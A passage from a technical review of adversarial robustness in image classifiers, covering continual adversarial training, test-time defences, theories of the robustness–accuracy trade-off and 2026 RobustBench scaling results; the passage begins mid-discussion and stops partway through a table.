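The penalty helped anyway. The next table compares the accuracy, in percent, of two ways of updating the model. The "newest only" method fine-tunes on the latest kind of alteration without a penalty. The "mixed" method uses the penalty and keeps training on all the known kinds, more often choosing the ones the model does badly on. Figures in italics are for alterations that had not yet appeared in training.

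| Latest alteration in training | Method | Clean | L2 | Spatial | Maximum norm | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | No penalty | 91.2 | 69.7 | *2.1* | *28.4* | *44.9* |
| L2 | Penalty | 89.4 | 69.8 | *48.2* | *34.0* | *65.5* |
| Spatial | Newest only | 80.9 | 45.5 | 54.5 | *6.1* | *42.0* |
| Spatial | Mixed | 86.0 | 59.2 | 65.1 | *15.4* | *63.3* |
| Maximum norm | Newest only | 88.0 | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | *63.5* |
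| Maximum norm | Mixed | 86.6 | 68.0 | 61.6 | 36.6 | *72.2* |
| Colour | Newest only | 90.4 | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 |
| Colour | Mixed | 87.6 | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 |

Under the newest-only method, accuracy on spatial distortions rose from 2.1% to 54.5% when they appeared, then fell to 3.9% after two more updates. Clean accuracy rose by 9.5 points over those two updates. The final model was only 2.5% accurate against an attacker who could choose the most harmful of the four alterations for each image. The mixed method kept 34.9% accuracy against this attacker, and its clean accuracy was 2.8 points lower. A developer who checked only clean accuracy and the latest attack would have thought the newest-only updates were going well.

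Both parts of the mixed method contributed to this result. Training on all known kinds without the penalty gave 29.4%, and training on only the newest kind with the penalty gave 19.2%. Each update took about three hours. The initial training took 17 hours with the penalty, about twice as long as without it.

Retraining from scratch on all four kinds of attack took 13 hours with a fast method and 61 hours with the most thorough one. The thorough method was slightly more robust, at 37.4%, but its clean accuracy was only 84.3%. On two other sets of images, retraining from scratch did better than updating, and Dai and colleagues say it is still unclear which approach is best. They optimise the test attacks against each updated model, but they introduce the kinds of attack in a fixed order, so no adversary chooses the next kind based on the weaknesses left by the last update.

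### Defences that adapt to each input

Some defences adapt while classifying an image, so no time passes between the attack and the response. These are the results for five of the nine that Croce and colleagues re-tested, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| What the defence does | Reported accuracy | Re-tested accuracy | Same model without it | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |
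| Adjusts the image until two modified copies get similar outputs | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
| Adjusts the image until a detector finds it normal | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Pulls the image's internal features towards stable points | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Raises the model's confidence in its first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |

The first two defences made a non-robust model somewhat more robust, but it was still much less accurate under attack than a good adversarially trained model. The other three started from models that adversarial training had already made robust, and adapting to each input either made no difference or made them worse.

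The last defence appears to make the model much more robust but doesn't. It adjusts the image to make the model more confident in the label it first gave, even if that label is wrong. The label almost never changes, so the defence can't correct errors. But the model's confidence becomes high nearly everywhere, which removes the information that most attacks use to search. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that uses only labels, the model was 66.6% accurate with or without the defence.

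In another case, the testing software hid the weakness of the defence that uses stable points. Its developers had used AutoAttack to generate altered images on the underlying model, then tried them on the defended one. But AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find a successful change, and it often failed because the underlying model was already robust, so most of the test images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy with this procedure and 52.2% when they transferred altered images even where the attack had failed.

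They recommend checking whether attacks on the underlying model also work on the defended one, and comparing the two under several black-box attacks. They still consider the approach promising, but some of these defences slow prediction so much that they would be hard to use even if they worked.

### When fast updating helps

A defender can't retrain against an attack before noticing it. In the continual-training experiments, the defender learns exactly how each new alteration works, as if from a research paper, but operators often know much less. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Adversarial Defense*, assume that the defender receives only a few correctly labelled altered images per class from web crawlers, security staff or users. Waiting for more would make retraining easier but let more attacks succeed, so they designed their defence to learn from a few images. Their attackers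 know the classifier's architecture and training data but are unaware of the defence, so the tests can't show how well the defence would work against an adaptive adversary.

How soon a defender can notice an attack also depends on the attacker's access to the model. BAGS and HSJA may need thousands of related queries, so the defence of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues can interfere before these attacks succeed. An attacker with a copy of the model can run the whole search privately and submit only the finished image. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues accept that their defence does not protect against this and recommend combining it with adversarial training.

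A simple calculation shows how much the delay matters. If n altered inputs arrive each day and the model's error rate on them is e₀ before the update and e₁ afterwards, the number of errors over T days is

$$n\,\big[e_0\,t+e_1\,(T-t)\big]$$

where t is the number of days until the update is in place. Suppose that 1,000 spatially distorted images arrive each day for 30 days, and take the error rates from the continual-training table. A model initially trained without the penalty, then updated by the newest-only method after ten days, makes about 18,900 errors. Updating after one day reduces this to about 14,200. But a model that had the penalty from the start and received a mixed update after ten days makes only about 12,100. In this example, some resistance to unfamiliar attacks was worth more than nine days of faster updating, though it cost 1.7 points of clean accuracy before the attack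 appeared.

Training is often the smaller part of the delay. Replacing a three-hour update with a 61-hour one adds about two and a half days, which matters much less than taking an extra week or two to notice the attack. The calculation also weights all errors equally. If the first successful attack can do irreversible harm, even a very fast update comes too late, and the model's accuracy before the update matters most.

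Fast updating is also much less useful if old attacks return. The newest-only method left the model almost as vulnerable to spatial distortions as before it was trained on them, so an attacker could have succeeded by waiting for two more updates. Wang and colleagues address this by storing a compact summary of each earlier attack for every class, which takes less memory than keeping the images. In the Go experiments, the training data still contained games from all the earlier rounds, and with enough search each new version of the program usually beat every earlier adversary. The newest adversaries could usually beat the earlier versions of the program too, so going back to an older version in response to a new attack would probably not have helped.

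## Why does adversarial training lower clean accuracy?

Both the Go program and the continually updated CIFAR-10 classifier became somewhat worse at their ordinary tasks as they became more robust. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. Some argue that accuracy and robustness depend on different features of the data. Others blame too little training data, perturbation budgets large enough to change what an image shows, or flaws in current training methods. Much of the argument rests on proofs about artificial tasks, so it needs to be checked against real images.

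Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured how clean accuracy depends on the budget used in adversarial training:

| Images | Training budget ε | Clean accuracy | Change from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.36% | +0.05 points |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 98.99% | −0.32 points |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 97.37% | −1.94 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 89.64% | −2.56 points |
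| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 86.54% | −5.66 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 79.57% | −12.63 points |

The loss of clean accuracy grows with the perturbation budget and is much larger on photographs than on digits. Leaving clean images out of training explains only part of it. When Tsipras and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network on equal numbers of clean and attacked images at 8/255, clean accuracy rose to 84.72%, still 7.5 points below ordinary training, and accuracy under attack fell from 41.93% to 37.56%.

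### Weak features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras and colleagues prove that accuracy and robustness conflict in an artificial task similar to the one Tramèr and Boneh used to compare two kinds of attack. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has n weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

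Suppose that p = 0.95, n = 10,000 and η = 0.04. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. The average of the weak features leans towards the label by 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of this average is right more than 99.99% of the time. As in the earlier task, an attacker who can change every feature by 2η = 0.08 makes this second classifier almost always wrong. The attacker cannot flip the strong feature, so the first classifier remains 95% accurate.

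Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training of a standard type of linear classifier produces the fragile solution, with over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training makes the classifier ignore the weak features, so its clean and robust accuracy both equal p. Giving up nearly 5 points of clean accuracy is the correct response to the attacker in this task.

A more general theorem limits every classifier. Its proof uses an attacker who subtracts 2ηy from each weak feature, which gives the weak features the distribution they would have for the opposite label. If A is the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature matches the label, and B is its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature doesn't, the overall clean error rate is pA + (1 − p)B.

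After the attack, an input labelled +1 with a correct strong feature looks just like a clean input labelled −1 with a wrong one. The classifier gets the attacked input right exactly when it would get the clean one wrong, which happens at rate B. By the same reasoning, its accuracy on attacked inputs with a wrong strong feature is A. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − e, accuracy under this attack is therefore

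$$pB+(1-p)A\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\big[pA+(1-p)B\big]\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

The first inequality holds because p is at least one half, which makes p²/(1 − p) at least 1 − p. The second holds because the bracketed expression is the clean error rate, which is at most e.

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves.

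This conflict follows from three assumptions. First, the strong feature is sometimes wrong. If it were always right (p = 1), it would give perfect accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs. Second, the attacker's budget is at least 2η, enough to reverse the weak features completely. In the example, an attacker limited to changes of 0.02 would leave the average shifted 0.02 toward the correct label, and the classifier that uses it would still be 97.7% accurate. Third, the input contains no other robust information about the label. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assume no classifier is both robust and very accurate on this task. More training data would not help, because the limit holds even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

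Photographs may not satisfy the third assumption, because people recognise them easily despite small changes to the pixels. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current models may still depend on fragile features and lose accuracy when adversarial training stops them from using these.

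Their own evidence for this comes from linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave some weight to pixels only weakly related to the label, while the adversarially trained one gave these pixels none. Ordinary training on the more informative pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, and adding the weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. These results closely match the artificial task, but they come from a simple model trained on simple images.

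### Natural error and boundary error

A model can fail under attack because it already misclassifies the clean input or because the input is too close to the model's decision boundary, where its answer changes. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}$$

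Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change can push across the decision boundary. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under attack, so its natural error is 12.7% and its boundary error is at least 41.5%.

The training method of Zhang and colleagues, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind of error:

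$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here f(x) is the model's output for input x. The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for the clean and altered inputs, even when the clean answer is wrong. This pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The weight β (1/λ in Zhang and colleagues' notation) sets the balance between the two terms. With β = 0 this is ordinary training. With a very large β, the easiest solution is to give every input the same output, which no attack can change, but the model is then useless as a classifier.

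Zhang and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with different weights and tested it with 20 steps of PGD:

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Each added point of robustness lowers clean accuracy more as the weight rises. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 improved accuracy under attack by 18.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.3, while raising it from 1 to 5 improved accuracy under attack by only 6.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5.3. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 improved accuracy under attack by 4.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25.

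The split into two errors does not itself explain the loss of clean accuracy, because it holds for any classifier by definition and allows both errors to fall together. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a loss with these two terms limits how far robust error can exceed the lowest possible natural error. They show that this limit is nearly exact in the worst case, but that case is a distribution chosen for the proof. The table also covers only one method and one architecture. A wider network trained with β = 1 reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under the same attack, both higher than the smaller network's at the same β.

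### How far apart the classes are

If images from different classes are far enough apart, no permitted change can turn one into another, and an accurate and robust classifier must exist. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether images are this far apart in four datasets by finding the smallest maximum-norm distance between any two images with different labels. The datasets included SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

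| Images | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training image | Usual ε | Training-set distance as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |

The figures exclude a handful of duplicated or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. In every dataset, the closest pair of images from different classes is more than 2ε apart. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest such pair differs by about 54 brightness levels in at least one colour value, while the usual perturbation budget is eight levels.

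If all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can have 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy against changes smaller than r. It only has to choose the class that contains the nearest possible image. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier's answer stays correct. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness is not inherent in image classification. They point out that the classes in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues overlap, because the strong feature can be wrong and the weak features have no upper or lower limit.

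But building this classifier requires every possible image of each class, and no training set contains them all. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured distances only between collected images, so closer pairs may exist. They argue that such pairs must be rare because none appeared in the test sets.

Even when a robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a constructed family of tasks. Each task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a simple learning algorithm always finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. Yet the robust accuracy of any learning algorithm, averaged over the tasks, is below 51%. Ordinary learning is easy because the sign of one input coordinate gives the label in every task. A robust classifier has to use other coordinates, whose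 relationship to the label differs from task to task. The theorem does not contradict Yang and colleagues, but it means class separation alone cannot show that the loss of clean accuracy is avoidable in practice.

### Too little training data

A training set large enough for high clean accuracy may be far too small for robustness. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for two classes with inputs normally distributed around opposite averages. In a suitable version of the task, a single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. To resist maximum-norm changes of size ε, every learning algorithm needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of input values.

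Suppose an input has 10,000 values, each averaging +1 or −1 in a pattern whose signs flip between the two classes, with random noise of standard deviation 5. A learner can multiply a single training example by its label, +1 or −1, and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new input, the score averages about 10,000 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right.

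The weights are mostly noise, which largely cancels out on ordinary inputs. But an attacker can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the noise raises that sum to about 41,000. With ε = 0.5, the attack lowers the score by about 20,000, and the classifier is almost always wrong. Averaging 100 training examples reduces the noise in each weight tenfold, which lowers the sum to about 10,000. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,000, and the classifier is still almost always right.

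Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again needed many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounded each value back to +1 or −1 did not. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, which may be why models can become robust on MNIST with so little loss of clean accuracy. When the researchers enlarged the SVHN training set, clean accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did.

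This theory explains low robust accuracy better than it explains a fall in clean accuracy. In the numerical case, the extra examples improve robustness without lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) prove in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adding altered examples with perfectly correct answers can make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs if it has too little data.

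A version of their three-number example shows how. Suppose the correct output is always the first number plus the third, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with answer 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner uses the smallest, (0, 0, 1). Now suppose training adds an altered input, (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). This moves the first weight closer to its true value of 1 but the second further from its true value of 0.

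Whether this helps depends on the ordinary inputs. If the first two numbers vary independently around zero, the first typically by 1 and the second by 3, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.5. Adding a third training example, (0, 1, 0) with answer 0, reduces the error to zero, because only the correct weights, (1, 0, 1), fit all three examples. With this example but without the altered one, the error would still be 1.

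Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the same effect by fitting a curve to a staircase. With few data points, ordinary training finds a straight line that follows the staircase closely overall. Adding altered points makes the curve fit the flat steps near the training data, but it bends away from the staircase where data are scarce. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), which uses a similar staircase, notes that with points from the whole line, the robust fit would be more accurate than the ordinary one.

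On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. They suggest that it would disappear with unlimited data, but this is an extrapolation. Tsipras and colleagues observed the opposite trend. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, and it lowered clean accuracy only as they added more images. The two findings may describe different parts of the same curve. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that with a weak enough adversary, the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero.

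The loss also looks like a problem of generalisation when training and test images are compared. Yang and colleagues report these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Under PGD, training images | Under PGD, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

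Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 10.3 points on the test images but by only 0.2 points on the training images. The network was both accurate and robust on the images it learned from. This is only limited evidence against a real conflict between accuracy and robustness in the task, because large networks can memorise even randomly labelled images and so could fit the training set despite such a conflict.

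Results on SVHN suggest that poor generalisation is only part of the cause. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. The adversarially trained network then did as well on clean test images as on clean training images, but its clean accuracy was still 93.1%, compared with 96.7% for ordinary training with dropout. Overfitting cannot explain this 3.6-point difference. The difference does not prove an unavoidable conflict between robustness and clean accuracy, however, because dropout may have limited how well the network fitted its training images.

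### Permitted changes that alter the true label

The definition of robust accuracy assumes that no permitted change alters the correct answer. If the budget is large enough to allow such changes, adversarial training trains the model to give wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the input is a number between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. With ε = 0.1, the number 0.32 is in a positive stripe, and an attacker can move it to 0.28, which is in a negative stripe, but the robust-accuracy test still counts only "positive" as correct.

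In this task, every number is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so a classifier that labels every number correctly has 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. A classifier that always answers "positive" scores 50% on both, so it looks more robust even though it has learned nothing about the stripes.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found the same problem in MNIST. They altered 100 test digits to resemble digits of another class, keeping the alterations within the perturbation budget ε, then asked people to label them. They counted a digit as changed if more than 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label. With ε = 0.3, a common budget for MNIST, an automated procedure changed 21% of the digits and manual editing changed 26%. With ε = 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

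They then tested a classifier proven to keep the correct original label on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. It agreed with human labellers on 60% of the digits altered within this limit by the automated procedure and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was valid, but it often guaranteed an answer that people considered wrong. More robust models also disagreed with people more often.

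These results limit what we can conclude from class separation. MNIST images of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, so they pass the test of Yang and colleagues even at ε = 0.3, which requires a distance of 0.6. But a perturbation of at most 0.3 can still change an image's meaning by moving it into the space between the classes. A distance measure that always matched human judgement would avoid this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could classify every image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

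Changed labels probably explain little of the clean-accuracy loss on current benchmarks. Tramèr and colleagues found errors on altered digits, which seldom appear in an ordinary test set. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Tsipras and colleagues measured a drop of only about two points in clean accuracy, and a network with the same budget in Zhang and colleagues' comparison kept 99.4%. On CIFAR-10, the loss had already reached 2.6 points at a budget of two brightness levels, which is far too small to turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog. Changed labels matter more at larger budgets. Raghunathan and colleagues report a proof by Min and colleagues that, in the setting Min and colleagues studied, clean accuracy and robustness still conflict even with unlimited data once the changes are large enough to alter the correct answer.

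### Recent work on causes

Work from 2025 and 2026 looks more closely at which features and images adversarial training handles badly. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, argue that adversarial training can fail to learn useful features at all. In their example, 60% of the images in a class contain two recognisable features, 20% contain only the first, and 20% only the second. A network that has learned the first feature still needs the second to recognise the last 20%.

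In ordinary training, learning the second feature always reduces the error. In adversarial training, a newly learned feature is at first easy to attack, so using it can make the network less robust on the 60% of images it already recognises. If that harm outweighs the gain on the last group, adversarial training does not favour learning the feature, and the network keeps misclassifying those images even without an attack. With Zhou and Pei's chosen constants, learning the second feature raises their measure of robust training error by about 0.15. They did not measure these constants in a trained network, so the calculation shows only that the effect is possible.

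Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Robust Alignment*. They identified CIFAR-10 training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack could make it misclassify with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. They then trained networks with these images perturbed less, or not at all. Robustness hardly changed, but clean accuracy did, and it improved with a suitable smaller budget. Robustness fell greatly when the other images were perturbed less.

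Adversarial training therefore seems to lose some clean accuracy with almost no gain in robustness, at least for this architecture and set of images. Wang and colleagues attribute this loss to a mismatch between changes in the input and changes in the network's internal representation. The experiment supports the finding about images near the boundary more strongly than this mechanism, since fully altered images near the boundary could also harm training by being too hard to learn from.

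### Which explanations hold on real images

Tsipras and colleagues proved that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable only for a constructed task. The striped example, Schmidt and colleagues' sample-size bound, and the result that robust classifiers can exist but be unlearnable also concern constructed tasks. The proof that altered examples can raise clean error applies to linear regression without noise. Yang and colleagues' existence theorem is more general, but it assumes that all possible images are separated, which they could check only for images in existing datasets.

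On real photographs, the best-supported explanation is that current methods generalise poorly from the available data. The large gap between accuracy on training images and on test images measures this directly, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that extra unlabelled images raised both clean accuracy and robustness. The experiment with images near the boundary adds evidence that the training method itself lowers accuracy more than necessary. Results on handwritten digits directly support the explanation that classifiers depend on weak features. This would also fit the loss at small perturbation budgets on CIFAR-10, but the evidence does not show that an accurate photograph classifier has to use such features. It is not known whether some loss would remain with unlimited data and a better training method.

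## How much of the lost clean accuracy can be recovered?

On CIFAR-10, researchers have recovered most of the clean accuracy that early adversarially trained networks lost, if the baseline is an ordinary network of moderate size. They did this mainly with more training images and larger networks. Changes to the training method have helped less, and some apparent gains disappeared under attacks designed for the new method.

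### Leading scores in 2026

The maximum-norm scores for CIFAR-10 below come from the RobustBench leaderboard as of 2 April 2026. The other scores come from RobustBench's tables of released models as of 22 May 2026. Robust accuracy here means the lowest known accuracy under AutoAttack or a stronger attack.

| Images and permitted change | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
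| CIFAR-10, maximum norm, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| | Most robust model | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm, 0.5 | Most robust model | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, maximum norm, 4/255 | Most robust model | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| | Robust ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
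| | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.0% |

Scores under different threat models are not comparable. For example, an attacker who moves every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes an L2 change of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget in the table.

Under the maximum norm, the leading CIFAR-10 model has 6.5 points more clean accuracy and 29.7 points more robust accuracy than the network of Mądry and colleagues. Its clean accuracy is 1.1 points below the ordinary network's, but that network is much smaller and was trained on far fewer images, and more accurate ones exist. RobustBench's separate lists for common corruptions, such as blur, include models with 96.66% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 81.38% on ImageNet. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10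 at about 100%, which would leave the leading robust model about six points behind.

The leading ImageNet model is more accurate on clean images than the ordinary ResNet-50, but this is because its architecture is newer and larger. The two ResNet-50 networks differ by 12.5 points in clean accuracy.

### More training images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Developers have added photographs from elsewhere, as well as images from generative models. RobustBench lists several networks with the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, that differ in their training images:

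| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| With extra photographs (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| With 1 million generated images (2021) | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| With 100 million generated images (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| With 50 million images from a better generator (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The last network gained 8.0 points of clean accuracy and 13.6 points of robust accuracy over the first. The quality of the generated images seems to matter more than their number, since 50 million better images were more effective than 100 million older ones. The networks' training methods also differed, so the images may not account for the whole improvement.

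We would expect gains on both measures if much of the loss comes from poor generalisation. But extra images could also make an ordinary network more accurate, so a robust network that gains eight points may not have closed the gap by eight points.

### Larger networks and more computation

Making the network larger has improved robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. One team trained three sizes of network on CIFAR-10 with the same 100 million generated images. Going from the smallest to the largest raised robust accuracy from 58.50% to 66.10%, but clean accuracy only from 87.35% to 88.74%. On ImageNet, the largest of another team's four ConvNeXt networks scored 8.2 points higher than the smallest on robust accuracy and 4.3 points higher on clean accuracy.

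The computation is expensive because every training step includes an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues measure the cost in forward passes, where one forward pass means computing the network's output once. Ordinary training takes about three per step, one for the output and the equivalent of two for the gradient with respect to the weights. Their adversarial training takes about 27:

- Ten steps of PGD take 20, because each step needs an output and a gradient with respect to the image.
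- One more gives the clean output that the attack tries to move away from.
- The TRADES loss takes two for the clean and altered outputs, and the equivalent of four for the weight gradient over both.

Adversarial training therefore takes about nine times as much compute per step as standard training, before any increase in network size or number of images.

### How far scaling could go

Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tried to predict how much more computation would help. They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings, and the researchers measured their quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better. They then fitted this formula to the networks' test losses:

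$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

L is the TRADES loss, which includes both clean and attacked performance, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. β and ε are exponents here, not the TRADES weight and the perturbation budget.

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. The third depends on neither, so it sets a floor on the loss. The fitted floor was 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for hypothetical perfect images. The formula also predicted the losses for two sets of generated images that the researchers had left out of the fit. It fitted the worst images poorly, but a more complicated formula that covered them gave similar floors of 0.55 and 0.52.

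The fit also indicates how to divide computation between network size and training images. With good images, the number of weights and the number of images should grow at about the same rate, so a tenfold increase in computation should roughly triple each. By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network on more images, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network, and its clean accuracy was about the same.

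Their best network trained on 500 million image samples, including 300 million different generated images, and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. Compared with the previous record holder, its accuracy was 3.0 points higher under AutoAttack but only 0.4 points higher on clean images. In April 2026 it still led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which listed no entries dated after 2024. Better models may exist, because submission is voluntary.

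The fit predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time, even with unlimited perfect images. Their best network took a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extrapolates about a billionfold beyond their largest experiment. It also assumes that architectures and training methods stay the same. The prediction seems more reliable as evidence that scaling alone is impractical than as an estimate of the ceiling. The fit does not give a separate ceiling for clean accuracy.

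### Altered images that people misclassify

The predicted ceiling could come from an error in the fit or from altered images that are impossible to classify correctly. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues showed GPT-4 and three members of their team the altered versions of the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack.

The three people got about 64% of these images right on average, and GPT-4 got 44%. If the people had classified the other 7,371 altered images correctly, as the network did, their average accuracy over the whole test set would have been 90.46%. This is close to the ceiling from the scaling fit.

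The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed an object of the labelled class. They kept an image if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly or one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Others showed no recognisable object. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy was 79.49% and the estimate for people rose to 96.46%.

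These results suggest that perturbations within the 8/255 budget can sometimes change the true label of a small image, at least when the attack targets a very robust network. Such a network responds to features that people also use, so an attack on it is more likely to change what people see.

The study had only three participants, all from the research team. People also make mistakes on clean CIFAR-10 images, and the participants' accuracy on the altered images was 25% lower than on the clean ones. The close match between 90.46% and the scaling fit could be a coincidence, but the finding that some altered images have lost their original meaning doesn't depend on that match.

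### Changed losses, weaker alterations and guidance

Developers can also change the training loss, but a new loss often improves either clean or robust accuracy and lowers the other. For example, RobustBench lists two WideResNet-28-10 networks that were each trained with 20 million generated images. The one that used the newer *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* had 0.4 points higher robust accuracy and 0.3 points lower clean accuracy.

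Other methods vary the strength of the attack, or the weight of each image in the loss, according to how close the image is to the decision boundary. Their developers disagree about whether images near the boundary need more emphasis or less. Wang and colleagues, whose 2026 experiment on such images appeared in the previous section, collected the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes:

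| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD training | 56.56% | 25.02% |
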